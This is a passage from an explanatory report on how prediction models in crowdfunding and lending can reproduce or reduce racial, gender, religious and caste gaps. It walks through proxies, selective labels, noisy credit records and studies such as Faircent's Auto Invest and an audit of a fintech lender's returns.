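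Other racially charged events have had the opposite effect. According to Bai and colleagues, Andreea Gorbatai, Peter Younkin and Gordon Burtch found in a 2023 study that the success gap for Black creators on Kickstarter grew by about 10% in the 30 days after widely reported police shootings. But customers gave more business to Black-owned restaurants after Floyd's death.

The kind of decision may explain part of the difference. Kickstarter backers must judge whether a stranger will make a good product, and news that evokes racial stereotypes could make them more doubtful. Someone who gives to a cancer patient mainly needs to feel sympathy. The content of the news probably matters too, since protesters in 2020 asked people to support Black Americans, while coverage of migration often presented minorities as a threat. No study has tested these explanations together on the same platform.

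As with AI-related projects on Kickstarter, a model learns different patterns depending on when its training data were produced. A model trained to predict success from GoFundMe campaigns in June 2020 would learn a smaller racial gap than one trained on campaigns from the previous summer, even if the patients and their pages were the same.

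## How does a model that never sees race or gender come to encode them?

Deleting race and gender from a model's inputs leaves the rest of its training data unchanged. The outcomes in that data may reflect how people treated each group, and inputs such as credit history may differ between groups. A model trained on such data can reproduce prejudice, but it can also make errors that favour the disadvantaged group.

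### Labels that carry a prejudice

Suppose two groups of creators, A and B, each launch 1,000 equally good projects, and the crowd funds 500 of A's and 400 of B's. An accurate model would predict a 50% success rate for A's projects and 40% for B's. As with the salsa albums described earlier, it would predict funding correctly but underrate the quality of B's projects.

Repayment is a more objective label because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower, but it can still contain errors. A model can learn from a missed payment only if the lender reports it to a credit bureau, a company that keeps credit records. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgage applicants, Blattner and Nelson (2021) point out that some groups may borrow more often from lenders who don't report. If 20% of borrowers in both group A and group B miss payments, but lenders report all of A's cases and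 only half of B's, the data show 20% for A and 10% for B, so the model's error favours B.

### Permitted inputs that give away the group

In the crowdfunding example, a model that can't tell A from B predicts 45% for every project. Suppose the model is also given the creator's neighbourhood, and 800 of A's creators live in the north of the city and 200 in the south, while the reverse is true for B. The crowd funds 48% of the northern projects and 42% of the southern ones, so the model learns to predict a higher success rate for northern projects. On average it predicts 46.8% for A and 43.2% for B, a gap about a third as large as the true one.

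A model recovers more of the gap when it has more inputs of this kind. The table assumes that each input splits the groups 80 to 20, as the neighbourhood does, and that the inputs are unrelated within each group.

| Inputs that split the groups 80 to 20 | Average prediction for A | Average prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| One | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| Two | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Three | 48.3% | 41.7% |
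| Group membership itself | 50% | 40% |

Proxies also lead to wrong forecasts for individuals. If the neighbourhood is the only input, the model gives a creator from A who lives in the south a 42% chance of being funded, although the crowd funds 50% of creators like her.

These inputs affect the model's predictions only because the crowd treated the groups differently. If the crowd had funded 45% of each group's projects, the three inputs would reveal the creator's group just as well, but the model would predict 45% for everyone. So even if a model's inputs reveal a person's race, the model may not use it.

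In conventional US credit scoring, proxies may be a small problem. The law keeps salary, occupation and employer out of credit scores, as Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) note in *Credit Scores*. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research that found the usual scoring variables do not act as proxies for race or ethnicity. That finding doesn't cover lenders who also use occupation, education or online behaviour. Leaving out the most obvious proxies may not be enough. Fu and colleagues trained a model on Prosper's loans without using city or occupation as inputs, and still found suggestive evidence of gender and race bias in its predictions.

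### Loans nobody made

A risk model learns only from loans that lenders made, and its effect on a group depends on how the lenders chose borrowers. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, all with the same written record. In both groups, 40 have a 95% chance of repaying, 40 have an 80% chance and 20 have a 50% chance, so 80 would repay. A loan officer can tell these three kinds of applicant apart in conversation, but the data contain only the written record.

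The officer is prejudiced against B. He approves applicants from A who have at least an 80% chance of repaying, but from B only those with a 95% chance. Of A's 80 borrowers, 70 repay (87.5%), and of B's 40 borrowers, 38 repay (95%). A model trained on these loans, with enough proxies to tell the groups apart, will rate B as the safer group. It underestimates the risk of both groups, especially B.

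Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the more prejudiced a decision-maker is against a group, the more a model trained on the outcomes can favour that group. They call this bias reversal. The result holds when outcomes are known only for the people selected, the decision-maker holds the group to a different standard out of prejudice, and they know something useful that the data leave out. The paper's main example is police searches. Officers who search nearly every Black pedestrian find contraband on few of them, so a model trained on those searches would recommend searching fewer Black people.

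The result flips if the developer trains the model on a different label. In the loan example:

| What the model learns from | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of the loans the officer made | 87.5% | 95% |
| The officer's decisions (approved or not) | 80% | 40% |
| Repayment, counting each refusal as a default | 70% | 38% |
| *True repayment rate of all applicants* | *80%* | *80%* |

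The second and third methods copy the officer's prejudice, but they may still appeal to a firm that cares only about profit. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the first two methods in hiring and finds that learning from outcomes is more profitable when past prejudice is below a certain level, and copying the decisions is more profitable above it. This is probably because a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people from the group, so a model trained on their performance overestimates the group's other members.

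Other patterns of selection make a group look riskier than it is. If the best 40 borrowers in B go to a credit union, only the other 60 apply to the platform. If it lends to all 60 and 42 repay, the repayment rate is 70%, and the model will overestimate the risk of the best 40 if they ever apply. An officer who approved all 100 of B's applicants to help the group could also make it look riskier. He would record a repayment rate of 80%, against 87.5% for A, and the model would rank B lower because he had been more lenient. Refusing B's applicants at random would not change the model's prediction for B, apart from chance variation.

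An error in B's favour can also do harm. On the one-year loan described earlier, a lender who expects 5% of borrowers to default charges 5.3% interest. If 20% default, the lender loses about 16 cents on each dollar lent, and the defaulters end up with damaged credit records.

Lenders have no repayment outcomes for many applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines the 390,644 applications that LendingClub received in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. Nearly half of the applicants, 180,903, had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub lent to none of them. The records also aren't fully comparable, because they list the amount requested for refused applicants and, for borrowers, the amount lent, which LendingClub may have reduced.

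How a model fills this gap depends on its type. Suppose 20% of borrowers with a score of 700 default, and 25% of those with a score of 660. If the data includes no one with a lower score, logistic regression continues the trend and predicts about 37% at a score of 580, while a decision tree still predicts 25%, which is probably too low. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) therefore uses logistic regression to guess the outcomes of some refused applicants, and adds only the cases with the most extreme scores to the training data. Lenders call such methods reject inference. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), most techniques for making models fair don't account for the missing outcomes.

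### Thin and noisy records

A credit record can also be less informative for one group than for another. Suppose a credit score equals a person's true creditworthiness plus a random error, and the average is 680 in both groups. Someone who scores 760 is probably more creditworthy than average but also a little lucky, so a careful lender moves the score part of the way back to 680. The lender keeps a fraction *V* / (*V* + *E*) of the distance from the average, where *V* is the variance of true creditworthiness and *E* is the variance of the error.

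Suppose *E* is a quarter of *V* in group A, so the lender keeps four-fifths of the distance and treats 760 as 744. In group B, the error has twice the standard deviation, which makes *E* equal to *V*. The lender keeps half the distance and treats 760 as 720. With a cut-off of 730, only the applicant from A gets the loan. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's race, because it can see which files are thin.

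Noise also helps weak applicants. A score of 600 counts as 616 in group A but as 640 in group B, which has noisier records. A lender with a high cut-off will therefore approve too few people from group B, and a lender with a low cut-off may approve too many.

Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion credit records for 50 million Americans to measure the noise. They handled the selective labels problem by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans, in the next two years. The credit score VantageScore 3.0 predicted default with an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

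Blattner and Nelson built several models, with up to 219 variables from the credit records, to see whether a better model would narrow the gap in accuracy. Neither training separate models for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight in the training data narrowed it much, which suggests that showing race to the model wouldn't help much either.

Differences in credit records explained 46% to 53% of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with past credit trouble, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a severe default on file. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because minority applicants' incomes were more exposed to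 shocks that no credit record can predict. Adding data on payday loans didn't narrow it.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated the effect on mortgage approvals. Banks lend more just before regulators examine their record in poorer communities, and the extra loans show how well applicants who would normally be narrowly rejected repay. From this and other data, they estimated that the standard deviation of the error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it was inefficient to refuse.

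These figures depend on a simplified model of lending in which risk and error both follow a bell curve, but the model implies a 5% gap in AUC for minority applicants, close to the 7% measured directly. The researchers also inferred minority status from names and addresses and grouped all minorities together, so the results may not hold for each group.

Albanesi and Vamossy argue, by contrast, that better models can help. They trained a combination of a neural network and boosted trees on Experian credit records for a million US households. Its AUC averaged about 0.91, against 0.85 for a widely used credit score, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute the improvement to how the model handles thin files and past defaults, which Blattner and Nelson considered limits of the data.

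Differences between the two studies could explain part of the conflict. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, and their own models were only about as accurate as the commercial score. Albanesi and Vamossy covered everyone with a credit record, including people already behind on their debts, whose future defaults are easier to predict. Their records included ZIP codes but not race, so their results for minorities are probably less precise than those for young people. A good model can probably extract more from a thin file than older scores do, but missing payment history limits any model.

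### Equal records, unequal risks

People with the same record can have different risks because of things the data leave out, such as savings or relatives who could help in an emergency. Suppose equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B have the same record, but 15% of those in A and 20% of those in B would default. A model that can't tell the groups apart predicts 17.5% for everyone, which is too high for A and too low for B. On the simple one-year loan, a lender using the model would charge them all about 21% interest. The fair rate would be 17.6% for A and 25% for B, so A's borrowers partly pay for B's defaults.

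In this case, leaving group membership out of the model favours the riskier group. If B's record made its members look riskier than they were, they would pay too much instead. Coots and colleagues measured this kind of miscalibration in their audit of a fintech platform.

A proxy reduces the average error. With the neighbourhoods from the earlier example, the model predicts 16% in the north and 19% in the south. Its average prediction is now 16.6% for A and 18.4% for B, which is closer to the truth for both groups. But people from A who live in the south have a true risk of 15% and now get a prediction of 19%, so they are worse off than when the model ignored neighbourhoods.

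Miscalibration can also come from noise. Suppose the average applicant scores 700 in group A and 660 in group B, and the scores contain the same amount of error in both groups. If the formula above keeps four-fifths of a score's distance from its group's average, a score of 740 corresponds to a true score of about 732 in A and 724 in B. B's applicants will therefore default more often than A's at the same score, even though the score isn't tilted towards either group. Blattner and Nelson found the same pattern in simulations and warn against taking it as proof that a score is biased.

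### More flexible models

Replacing a simple model with a flexible one can change the predictions for a group even if the inputs stay the same. In this example, each group has 150 applicants, and applicants with the same debt have the same risk, whatever their group.

| Debt | True default rate | Simple model | Flexible model | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2% | 4% | 40 | 60 |
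| Middle | 4% | 8% | 4% | 80 | 20 |
| High | 16% | 14% | 16% | 30 | 70 |

The simple model has to fit a straight line, so it overestimates the risk of people with middling debts. The flexible model corrects this, which lowers their predicted risk. These people make up 53% of group A but only 13% of group B. The average predicted risk falls from 7.6% to 6.4% for A and rises from 8.4% to 9.6% for B. The gap between the groups grows from 0.8 to 3.2 points, although the flexible model predicts everyone's risk correctly and neither model used group membership. If more of B's applicants had middling debts, B would have gained instead.

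A flexible model could also widen the gap by combining the permitted inputs to infer a person's race. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal?*. They tried to separate it from the legitimate gains of flexibility by comparing logistic regression with more flexible machine-learning models on US mortgages. In an earlier summary of their work on the economics site VoxEU, which describes about 10 million loans from 2009 to 2013, the flexible model lowered predicted risk for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

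To see why, the researchers improved the simple model in two steps. They first added the borrower's race to the logistic regression, then replaced the regression with a random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees. If the forest did better mainly because it could work out people's race, adding race to the regression should have produced most of the improvement. It produced less than 10%, so most of the gain came from better use of information such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The order of the steps affects the exact share but not the conclusion.

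Who gains also depends on whether the lender is approving loans or setting interest rates. When the researchers used the predictions to simulate lending, interest rates among approved borrowers became more unequal between groups, but the flexible model helped disadvantaged groups get approved. Borrowers who would have been approved anyway just pay more, but someone who would have been refused may prefer an expensive mortgage to none.

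By contrast, Albanesi and Vamossy's model ranked young and low-income borrowers as safer than the conventional score did, and in most cases minority borrowers too, especially those who went on to repay. The length of a person's credit history accounted for 8% of the variation in the model's rankings, compared with 15% for the conventional score. This lower weight helps young people, who can't have long histories.

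The two results are compatible because Fuster and colleagues compared the new technology with a logistic regression for mortgages, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared it with a commercial score for all kinds of debt. Fuster and colleagues also had data only on mortgages that lenders had made, so their approval results depend on predictions for people unlike most of those in the data.

### Labels that people assign

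Some tasks have no recorded outcome, so people have to supply the labels. Perez, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *I call BS*, trained a model to detect fraud in medical crowdfunding campaigns as soon as they appear. They started with 192 fraud cases from GoFraudMe, a journalist's website that exposes scams on GoFundMe, and added 541 campaigns from GoFundMe and other platforms. Two annotators rated the campaigns on a scale from certainly fraudulent to certainly honest, and 704 were usable.

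The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.45 in the first round to 0.68 after they revised their guidelines. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. The final model used features of the text and images, such as readability, capital letters and the number of faces. It was 90% accurate, with an AUC of 0.96, on campaigns the annotators had been certain about.

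Perez and colleagues warn that the model could mistake honest campaigns for fraud if the writers have little education or are not native English speakers. They didn't measure how often this happens. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 campaigns are fraudulent, roughly the rate Perez and colleagues found among medical campaigns. A model that classifies 90% of each kind correctly catches 90 frauds and wrongly flags 90 honest campaigns. If non-native writers run 90 of the 900 honest campaigns, and the model wrongly flags 28% of theirs but only 8% of the others, they receive more than a quarter of the false flags. GoFundMe puts the rate of fraud below 0.1%, and if that is right, nearly every campaign the model flags is honest.

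The labels could add to the problem, because annotators treated a severe lack of engagement from donors as one warning sign of fraud. Kenworthy and colleagues found that medical campaigns for people who weren't White drew fewer donations, so the organisers of those campaigns might more easily look like frauds. Some of the model's accuracy may also come from how the researchers collected the campaigns. "Kidney" and "transplant" counted as signs of honesty in the model, but the researchers had included 350 of the campaigns because they concerned organ transplants, and the known frauds came from elsewhere.

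### Decisions that become training data

Once a lender uses a model, the resulting lending decisions determine what the next version can learn. Errors in a group's favour tend to correct themselves. In the example of the prejudiced loan officer, the model expects 95% of B's applicants to repay, so the lender approves all 100 of them. Only 80 repay, and the next model learns the true rate.

A lender's error against a group can last a long time. Suppose a lender approves groups with an expected repayment rate of at least 75% and tests a new group with ten loans. If the group's true rate is 80%, there is still a 32% chance that seven or fewer of the ten will repay. The lender would then stop lending to the group and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. With 1,000 trial loans, the chance of this mistake is below one in 10,000. Small groups are therefore more likely to be wrongly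 rejected, even when nobody is prejudiced against them. A lender could avoid this by continuing to approve a few applicants whom the model rejects, though some of them would default.

Credit records also reflect past lending decisions. Someone who is refused a loan builds less credit history, which makes her score less accurate. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the economists' term for an effect that outlasts its cause. Ranking on a crowdfunding site can have a similar effect. Employers and insurers use credit scores too, so a wrongly low score can keep someone from getting a job, and without the wage she is more likely to default.

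## Do gaps narrow when an algorithm replaces human lenders?

On Faircent, an Indian lending platform, people lend their own money to strangers. The platform screens the borrowers and sets each loan's interest rate, size and length, so lenders decide only whom to fund and how much to contribute. They see each borrower's name, home location, occupation and risk category. In India, a surname usually reveals a person's religion and sometimes their caste, the hereditary rank that Hindu tradition assigns to a family.

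In the second half of 2018, Faircent introduced a tool called Auto Invest. A lender chooses how much money to put into it and how to divide that money among low-, medium- and high-risk loans. Within each category, the tool proposes the borrowers whose loans are closest to full funding. It has no data on religion or caste, and it isn't designed to predict repayment. Lenders can reject its proposals and pick other borrowers.

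D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?*, compared the same lenders' choices before and after the lenders switched on the tool. The data cover 113,283 contributions that 2,818 lenders made to loans between January 2018 and March 2020. The researchers inferred religion from surnames and dates of birth, using a marriage registry of about 2.5 million people.

| Lenders | Hindu share of their borrowers, before and after | Muslim share of their borrowers, before and after |
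|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 86%, then 84% | 12%, then 13% |
| Muslim | 80%, then 86% | 18%, then 13% |

Hindu and Muslim lenders both favoured borrowers of their own religion when they chose for themselves. With the tool, both groups divided their contributions between Hindu and Muslim borrowers in nearly the same proportions, which were close to the mix of borrowers on the platform. But 99% of the contributions came from Hindu lenders, so Muslim borrowers' overall share rose only from about 12% to 13%.

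Before adopting the tool, Hindu lenders were 5.8 percentage points less likely than Muslim lenders to choose a Muslim borrower. The tool closed about three-quarters of that gap. Some lenders kept choosing many loans themselves, and those who put less than 40% of their money through the tool showed no significant change.

Lenders chose when to adopt the tool, so this was not an experiment. But Hindu and Muslim lenders moved in opposite directions, whereas a coinciding event, such as a recession that hit Muslim borrowers harder, would have pushed them all in the same direction. Differences between states also fit the explanation that lenders were biased. Hindu lenders' bias was 9.4 points in states where the Hindu nationalist BJP wins more votes, compared with 3.5 points elsewhere. Most borrowers lived in a different state from their lender, so the politics around the lender can't have affected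 their ability to repay.

### What favouritism cost the lenders

When Hindu lenders chose borrowers themselves, their Muslim borrowers were 4.6 percentage points less likely to default than their Hindu borrowers, in a sample where 29% of loans defaulted. This suggests the lenders held Muslims to a higher standard. After the lenders adopted the algorithmic tool, defaults fell by 11.2 points among their Hindu borrowers and 7.3 points among their Muslim borrowers. Their returns rose by 4.3 points on loans to Hindus and did not change significantly on loans to Muslims.

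The difference came mainly from a few very risky Hindu borrowers whom lenders had funded and the tool mostly avoided. Among loans with similar interest rates, sizes and lengths, Hindu and Muslim borrowers defaulted about equally often. Lenders could see the interest rates, which signalled the risk, but funded the loans anyway. Rossi's slides on the study describe the tool's choices within a risk category as almost random. Lenders therefore gained from a tool with no skill at picking borrowers, and a good risk model might have helped them more.

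Caste had a similar effect on lenders' choices. D'Acunto and colleagues used a program that guesses a person's caste roughly as an average Indian would, and looked at Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional castes. Shudras made up 31% of borrowers, and lenders' unaided choices matched that share. But the Shudra share of those choices fell to 27% among borrowers whose caste was easier to guess, and to 17% among the most recognisable. Once lenders used the tool, recognisability made no difference. Shudra lenders avoided recognisable Shudra borrowers even more than other lenders did, so favouritism towards one's own group can't explain the pattern.

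The abstract of the published article, by D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi, attributes 8% higher defaults and 7.3 percentage points lower returns to favouritism. The figure for returns is probably too high. It matches the average gain in the caste sample, where returns on loans to Shudras rose at least as much as returns on other loans. Ending favouritism can't explain the gain on loans to Shudras, the disfavoured group, as the researchers point out, so something else must have improved too. The average gain of 4.5 points in the religion sample is more convincing, because nearly all of it came from loans to Hindus.

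The estimates have also changed a lot. A draft from January 2021 reported 32% higher defaults and about 11% lower returns. The researchers could measure repayment only for loans that had closed by March 2020. The average loan ran for 22 months, and nearly four-fifths began in 2019 or later, so loans that ended early, through quick repayment or default, are probably over-represented. The finding that favouritism cost lenders money is fairly secure, but the amount is uncertain.

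### Dislike or mistaken belief?

Lenders seldom replaced the borrowers that the tool proposed. D'Acunto and colleagues infer that most lenders had mistaken beliefs about which borrowers would repay, because a Hindu lender who disliked lending to Muslims would have replaced the Muslim borrowers. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since replacing a borrower takes effort and someone with a mild dislike might not bother. The data also don't record which loans came from the tool, so the researchers had to judge from lenders' overall portfolios. Nor do they know whether lenders' beliefs changed. If they didn't, the gap would return when lenders switched the tool off.

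Favouring one's own group doesn't always lead to bad loans. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2012) studied an Indian bank that regularly moved its loan officers between branches, changing whether officers and borrowers shared a religion or caste. They found that a shared background improved the allocation of credit. Bank officers deal with local borrowers and may better understand those from their own community, whereas Faircent's lenders never meet their borrowers. Automating the bank's decisions could therefore remove useful information along with any prejudice.

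### Evaluators who favoured women

On other platforms, employees make the lending decisions. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied an Asian microlending platform whose average loan was about $450. Between January 2015 and September 2017, it received 311,200 applications and assigned them to evaluators at random. The evaluators, who worked without predictive software, approved 44% of the applications, and they approved women more often than men.

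Women also defaulted less often, so the higher approval rate alone doesn't show bias. Hu and colleagues built a model in which an evaluator approves a loan when

*z*[*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*] − *c* + *ε* > 0.

Here *p* is the evaluator's estimate of the chance of repayment, *a* is the profit if the borrower repays, *b* is the loss otherwise, *z* is the weight the evaluator puts on money and *ε* is random variation. Bias can enter through a belief that men are riskier, which lowers *p* for men, through a preference for women, which adds a penalty *c* to men's applications, or both.

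Repeat applications can show whether an evaluator believes men are less likely to repay or prefers to lend to women. Either would make the evaluator less likely to approve a man, so a single decision can't distinguish them. Once an evaluator has seen how a man repaid his last loan, they have less need to guess from his gender, so the effect of the belief fades but the effect of the preference doesn't. Hu and colleagues found both kinds of bias, and both favoured women. They estimated that an evaluator who believed a woman had a 70% chance of repaying would give an otherwise identical man about 68%.

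To avoid a selective labels problem, they measured the consequences using a month in which the platform approved everyone. They simulated the evaluators' decisions on these applicants and measured the equal opportunity gap, here women's approval rate minus men's among applicants who would repay. They also removed each bias from the simulation and trained an XGBoost model on the loans that the simulated evaluators approved.

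| Biases in the evaluators' decisions | Evaluators' gap | Evaluators' profit | Gap of XGBoost trained on their loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and preference | 9.7 points | Baseline | 7.5 points |
| Belief only | 6.9 points | 2.6% higher | 6.2 points |
| Preference only | 5.1 points | 3.9% higher | 7.4 points |
| Neither | 2.5 points | 6.1% higher | 5.6 points |

XGBoost had a smaller gap than the biased evaluators but a larger one than evaluators without bias. It learned from repayment, not from the evaluators' approvals, so its training labels did not contain their preference for women. But women repaid more often, and that alone can produce an equal opportunity gap, as with groups A and B earlier.

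The bias reversal described earlier would have led XGBoost to favour men. This didn't happen, probably because the simulated evaluators relied on recorded information.

Automation narrowed the gap more for new applicants, from 12.3 points under the biased evaluators to 6.9 under XGBoost, than for repeat applicants, whose gap fell from 5.1 to 2.1. With both biases removed, the gap for new applicants was smaller under the evaluators (2.0 points against 4.0), while the gap for repeat applicants was smaller under XGBoost (1.9 against 2.7). Hu and colleagues suggest training evaluators to be unbiased, then having them assess new applicants while the algorithm assesses repeat ones, but they didn't test whether training could remove the biases.

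The higher profits don't prove that evaluators were wrong about men. Evaluators rejected more than half of all applications and may have been too strict with everyone. If so, approving more men would raise profits even if men were exactly as risky as evaluators believed. In the simulation, removing the biases led the platform to approve more men without approving fewer women. If the platform had a fixed sum to lend, some women would lose their loans.

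All of these comparisons use simulated decisions, since the platform had not yet replaced its evaluators with an algorithm. The later version, *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (*Management Science*, 2025), also concludes that algorithms with no correction for fairness can reduce the evaluators' bias.

### Evidence from banks and mortgage lenders

Studies outside crowd platforms give mixed results. In Peru, a bank tried a psychometric test on small-business owners who applied for loans in 2012 and 2013. The test, taken on a tablet, measured traits such as personality and memory. The bank automatically offered a loan to anyone who scored above a threshold, and loan officers reviewed the rest. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compares applicants just above and just below the threshold, who should be nearly alike.

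Below the threshold, officers offered loans to women as often as to men, but women were 18% less likely to take out a loan, and their loans were 61% smaller. Above it, the researchers found no significant gender gap in offers, borrowing or loan size, and no sign of more defaults. The test's developer had built this version from 920 tests in Africa, so it couldn't have learned the habits of the Peruvian bank's officers. But only 304 of the 1,883 applicants borrowed from the bank, and finding no significant gap in such a small sample, within a narrow band of scores, doesn't prove equal treatment. The researchers also counted loans from other lenders, so the bank's officers may not account for the whole gap below the threshold.

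Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found less benefit from automation in US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages and charge lenders for the credit risk by a published formula. If that charge is the same for two borrowers, credit risk gives the lender no reason to set different interest rates. Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more than comparable borrowers, at a total extra cost of over $450 million a year across these loans and mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap at other lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller on some FHA mortgages.

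A 2019 working paper by the same researchers reported that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. It estimated that minority borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on a first home loan, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Automated approval may therefore be fair while pricing remains unequal, perhaps because lenders can use software to charge more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

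Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo compared human and automated decisions in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025). US mortgage lenders routinely run applications through underwriting software that doesn't use race. The software approved minority applicants less often, and they had lower credit scores and less equity on average. Recorded differences in risk explained all but one to two percentage points of the gap in refusals, and unrecorded risk explained at least part of the rest. Removing human discretion could therefore narrow the gap only a little.

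Automation had more effect on pandemic loans to small businesses under the Paycheck Protection Program, which Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. A reduction in prejudice may not explain all of the increase, because automation also makes small loans cheaper to process. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had little reason to predict default, and past differences in credit records mattered much less than they do for ordinary loans.

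### The gaps that remain

The prejudiced lender in the earlier example approved 80% of group A and 30% of group B. Replacing that lender with an accurate model that uses the same cut-off would reduce the gap in approval rates from 50 points to 40. The remaining 40 points come from differences in repayment probability, and a lender that wants only to predict repayment has no reason to remove them. A model that is less accurate than the lender, or that learns from flawed labels and thin records, would add gaps of its own. On Prosper, Fu and colleagues' model beat the crowd but still showed signs of gender and race bias.

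Auto Invest left no such gap on Faircent because it ignored differences between individuals in the same risk category. But Faircent had already screened the borrowers, mostly by algorithm, before any lender saw them. Dalits, whom the caste system ranks below all four castes, are about a sixth of India's population but were less than 2% of Faircent's borrowers. Some of the shortfall may be due to who applied, or to the requirement of a bank account. Whatever the cause, dividing money fairly among listed borrowers doesn't help people who were never listed.

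### When the crowd still chooses

Faircent's results may not carry over to a platform like Kickstarter. Lenders can hand over their choices because they want repayment and care little who provides it. Backers usually want a particular game or film, so few would let software choose for them. An algorithm that did choose for them could also copy the crowd's prejudice if it learned from past funding. Donors on GoFundMe might be more willing to let a tool spread their money across campaigns, but many give to someone they know.

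If the algorithm only advises, people can combine its prediction with their own beliefs. Gillis and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that removing group membership from the prediction may not narrow gaps in that case and can even widen them.

Suppose men and women with the same record both repay 85% of the time, and a lender approves anyone he thinks has at least an 82% chance of repaying. He wrongly believes that women repay ten points less often than men. If a platform shows him a score of 85% calculated without using gender, he may adjust it to 80% for a woman and 90% for a man, and refuse the woman. If he knows that the score already accounts for gender, he has no reason to adjust it, and he approves both.

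Gillis and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which predictions that used gender reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. The experiment involved one prediction task, not crowdfunding. On a crowdfunding platform, backers would also have to notice the score and trust it more than their own impression of the creator's name or photograph.

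## What do audits of lending algorithms find?

Auditors usually test a lending algorithm in one of two ways. Some obtain the lender's records and check whether its prices matched how borrowers repaid. Others submit applications that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's college, and compare the offers. Repayment records cover only people who got a loan, so they can miss unfair rejections that test applications might reveal. Test applications are never repaid, so they can't show whether differences in offers match differences in repayment.

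### Returns on 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues obtained unusually complete records from a US fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. For 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, they had every variable in the platform's risk model, the borrower's monthly payments and the platform's target return. The platform withheld its risk scores.

It also had no record of race or gender, so it estimated them with BISG and first names. A borrower with a 70% probability of being Black was given a weight of 0.7 in the results for Black borrowers. The researchers pooled all the loans and repayments for each group and calculated the internal rate of return. The table also shows the average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan including fees.

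| Borrowers | Default rate | Average APR | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Under the profit test described earlier, accurate prices should produce about the same return from every group. These returns suggest that the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk, and women too much compared with men.

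The break-even table for three-year loans allows a rough check of whether interest rates matched default risk, since each extra percentage point of risk adds about half a point of interest. Hispanic borrowers defaulted 1.7 points more often than White borrowers, so lenders would need about 0.9 points more interest to break even, and these borrowers paid 0.9 points more. Black borrowers defaulted 2.7 points more often than White borrowers, which would require about 1.4 points more interest, but they paid only 0.8 points more. Women defaulted 1.3 points less often than men but paid almost the same rate.

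### Other explanations for the gaps

The platform was not risk-neutral. It wanted higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have deliberately accepted lower returns from safer borrowers. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's target returns for them were slightly higher. The targets also differed very little between groups. In an earlier draft, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, the average target for every group was between about 6.7% and 6.8%.

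Loans to Black borrowers and men may also have earned less because these borrowers shopped around more and accepted only low-priced offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used the 2019 loans to fit a formula that predicts a loan's return from the borrower's risk, the loan amount and the APR. They then applied it to people the platform approved between 2021 and 2023, as if everyone had accepted the first offer. Predicted returns were still lower for Black borrowers and men.

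This test relies on predicted returns for many people who never took a loan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In the same data, Black applicants accepted 16.4% of the approvals they received and White applicants 13.4%, which is hard to reconcile with Black borrowers being choosier. Men accepted slightly less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so comparison shopping could explain a little of the gender gap.

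### Rebuilding the risk model

The remaining explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. The researchers didn't have the platform's scores, so they trained their own XGBoost model on the same variables, leaving out race and gender. They trained it on four-fifths of the loans, predicted defaults in the other fifth, and repeated this until every loan had a prediction. The model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

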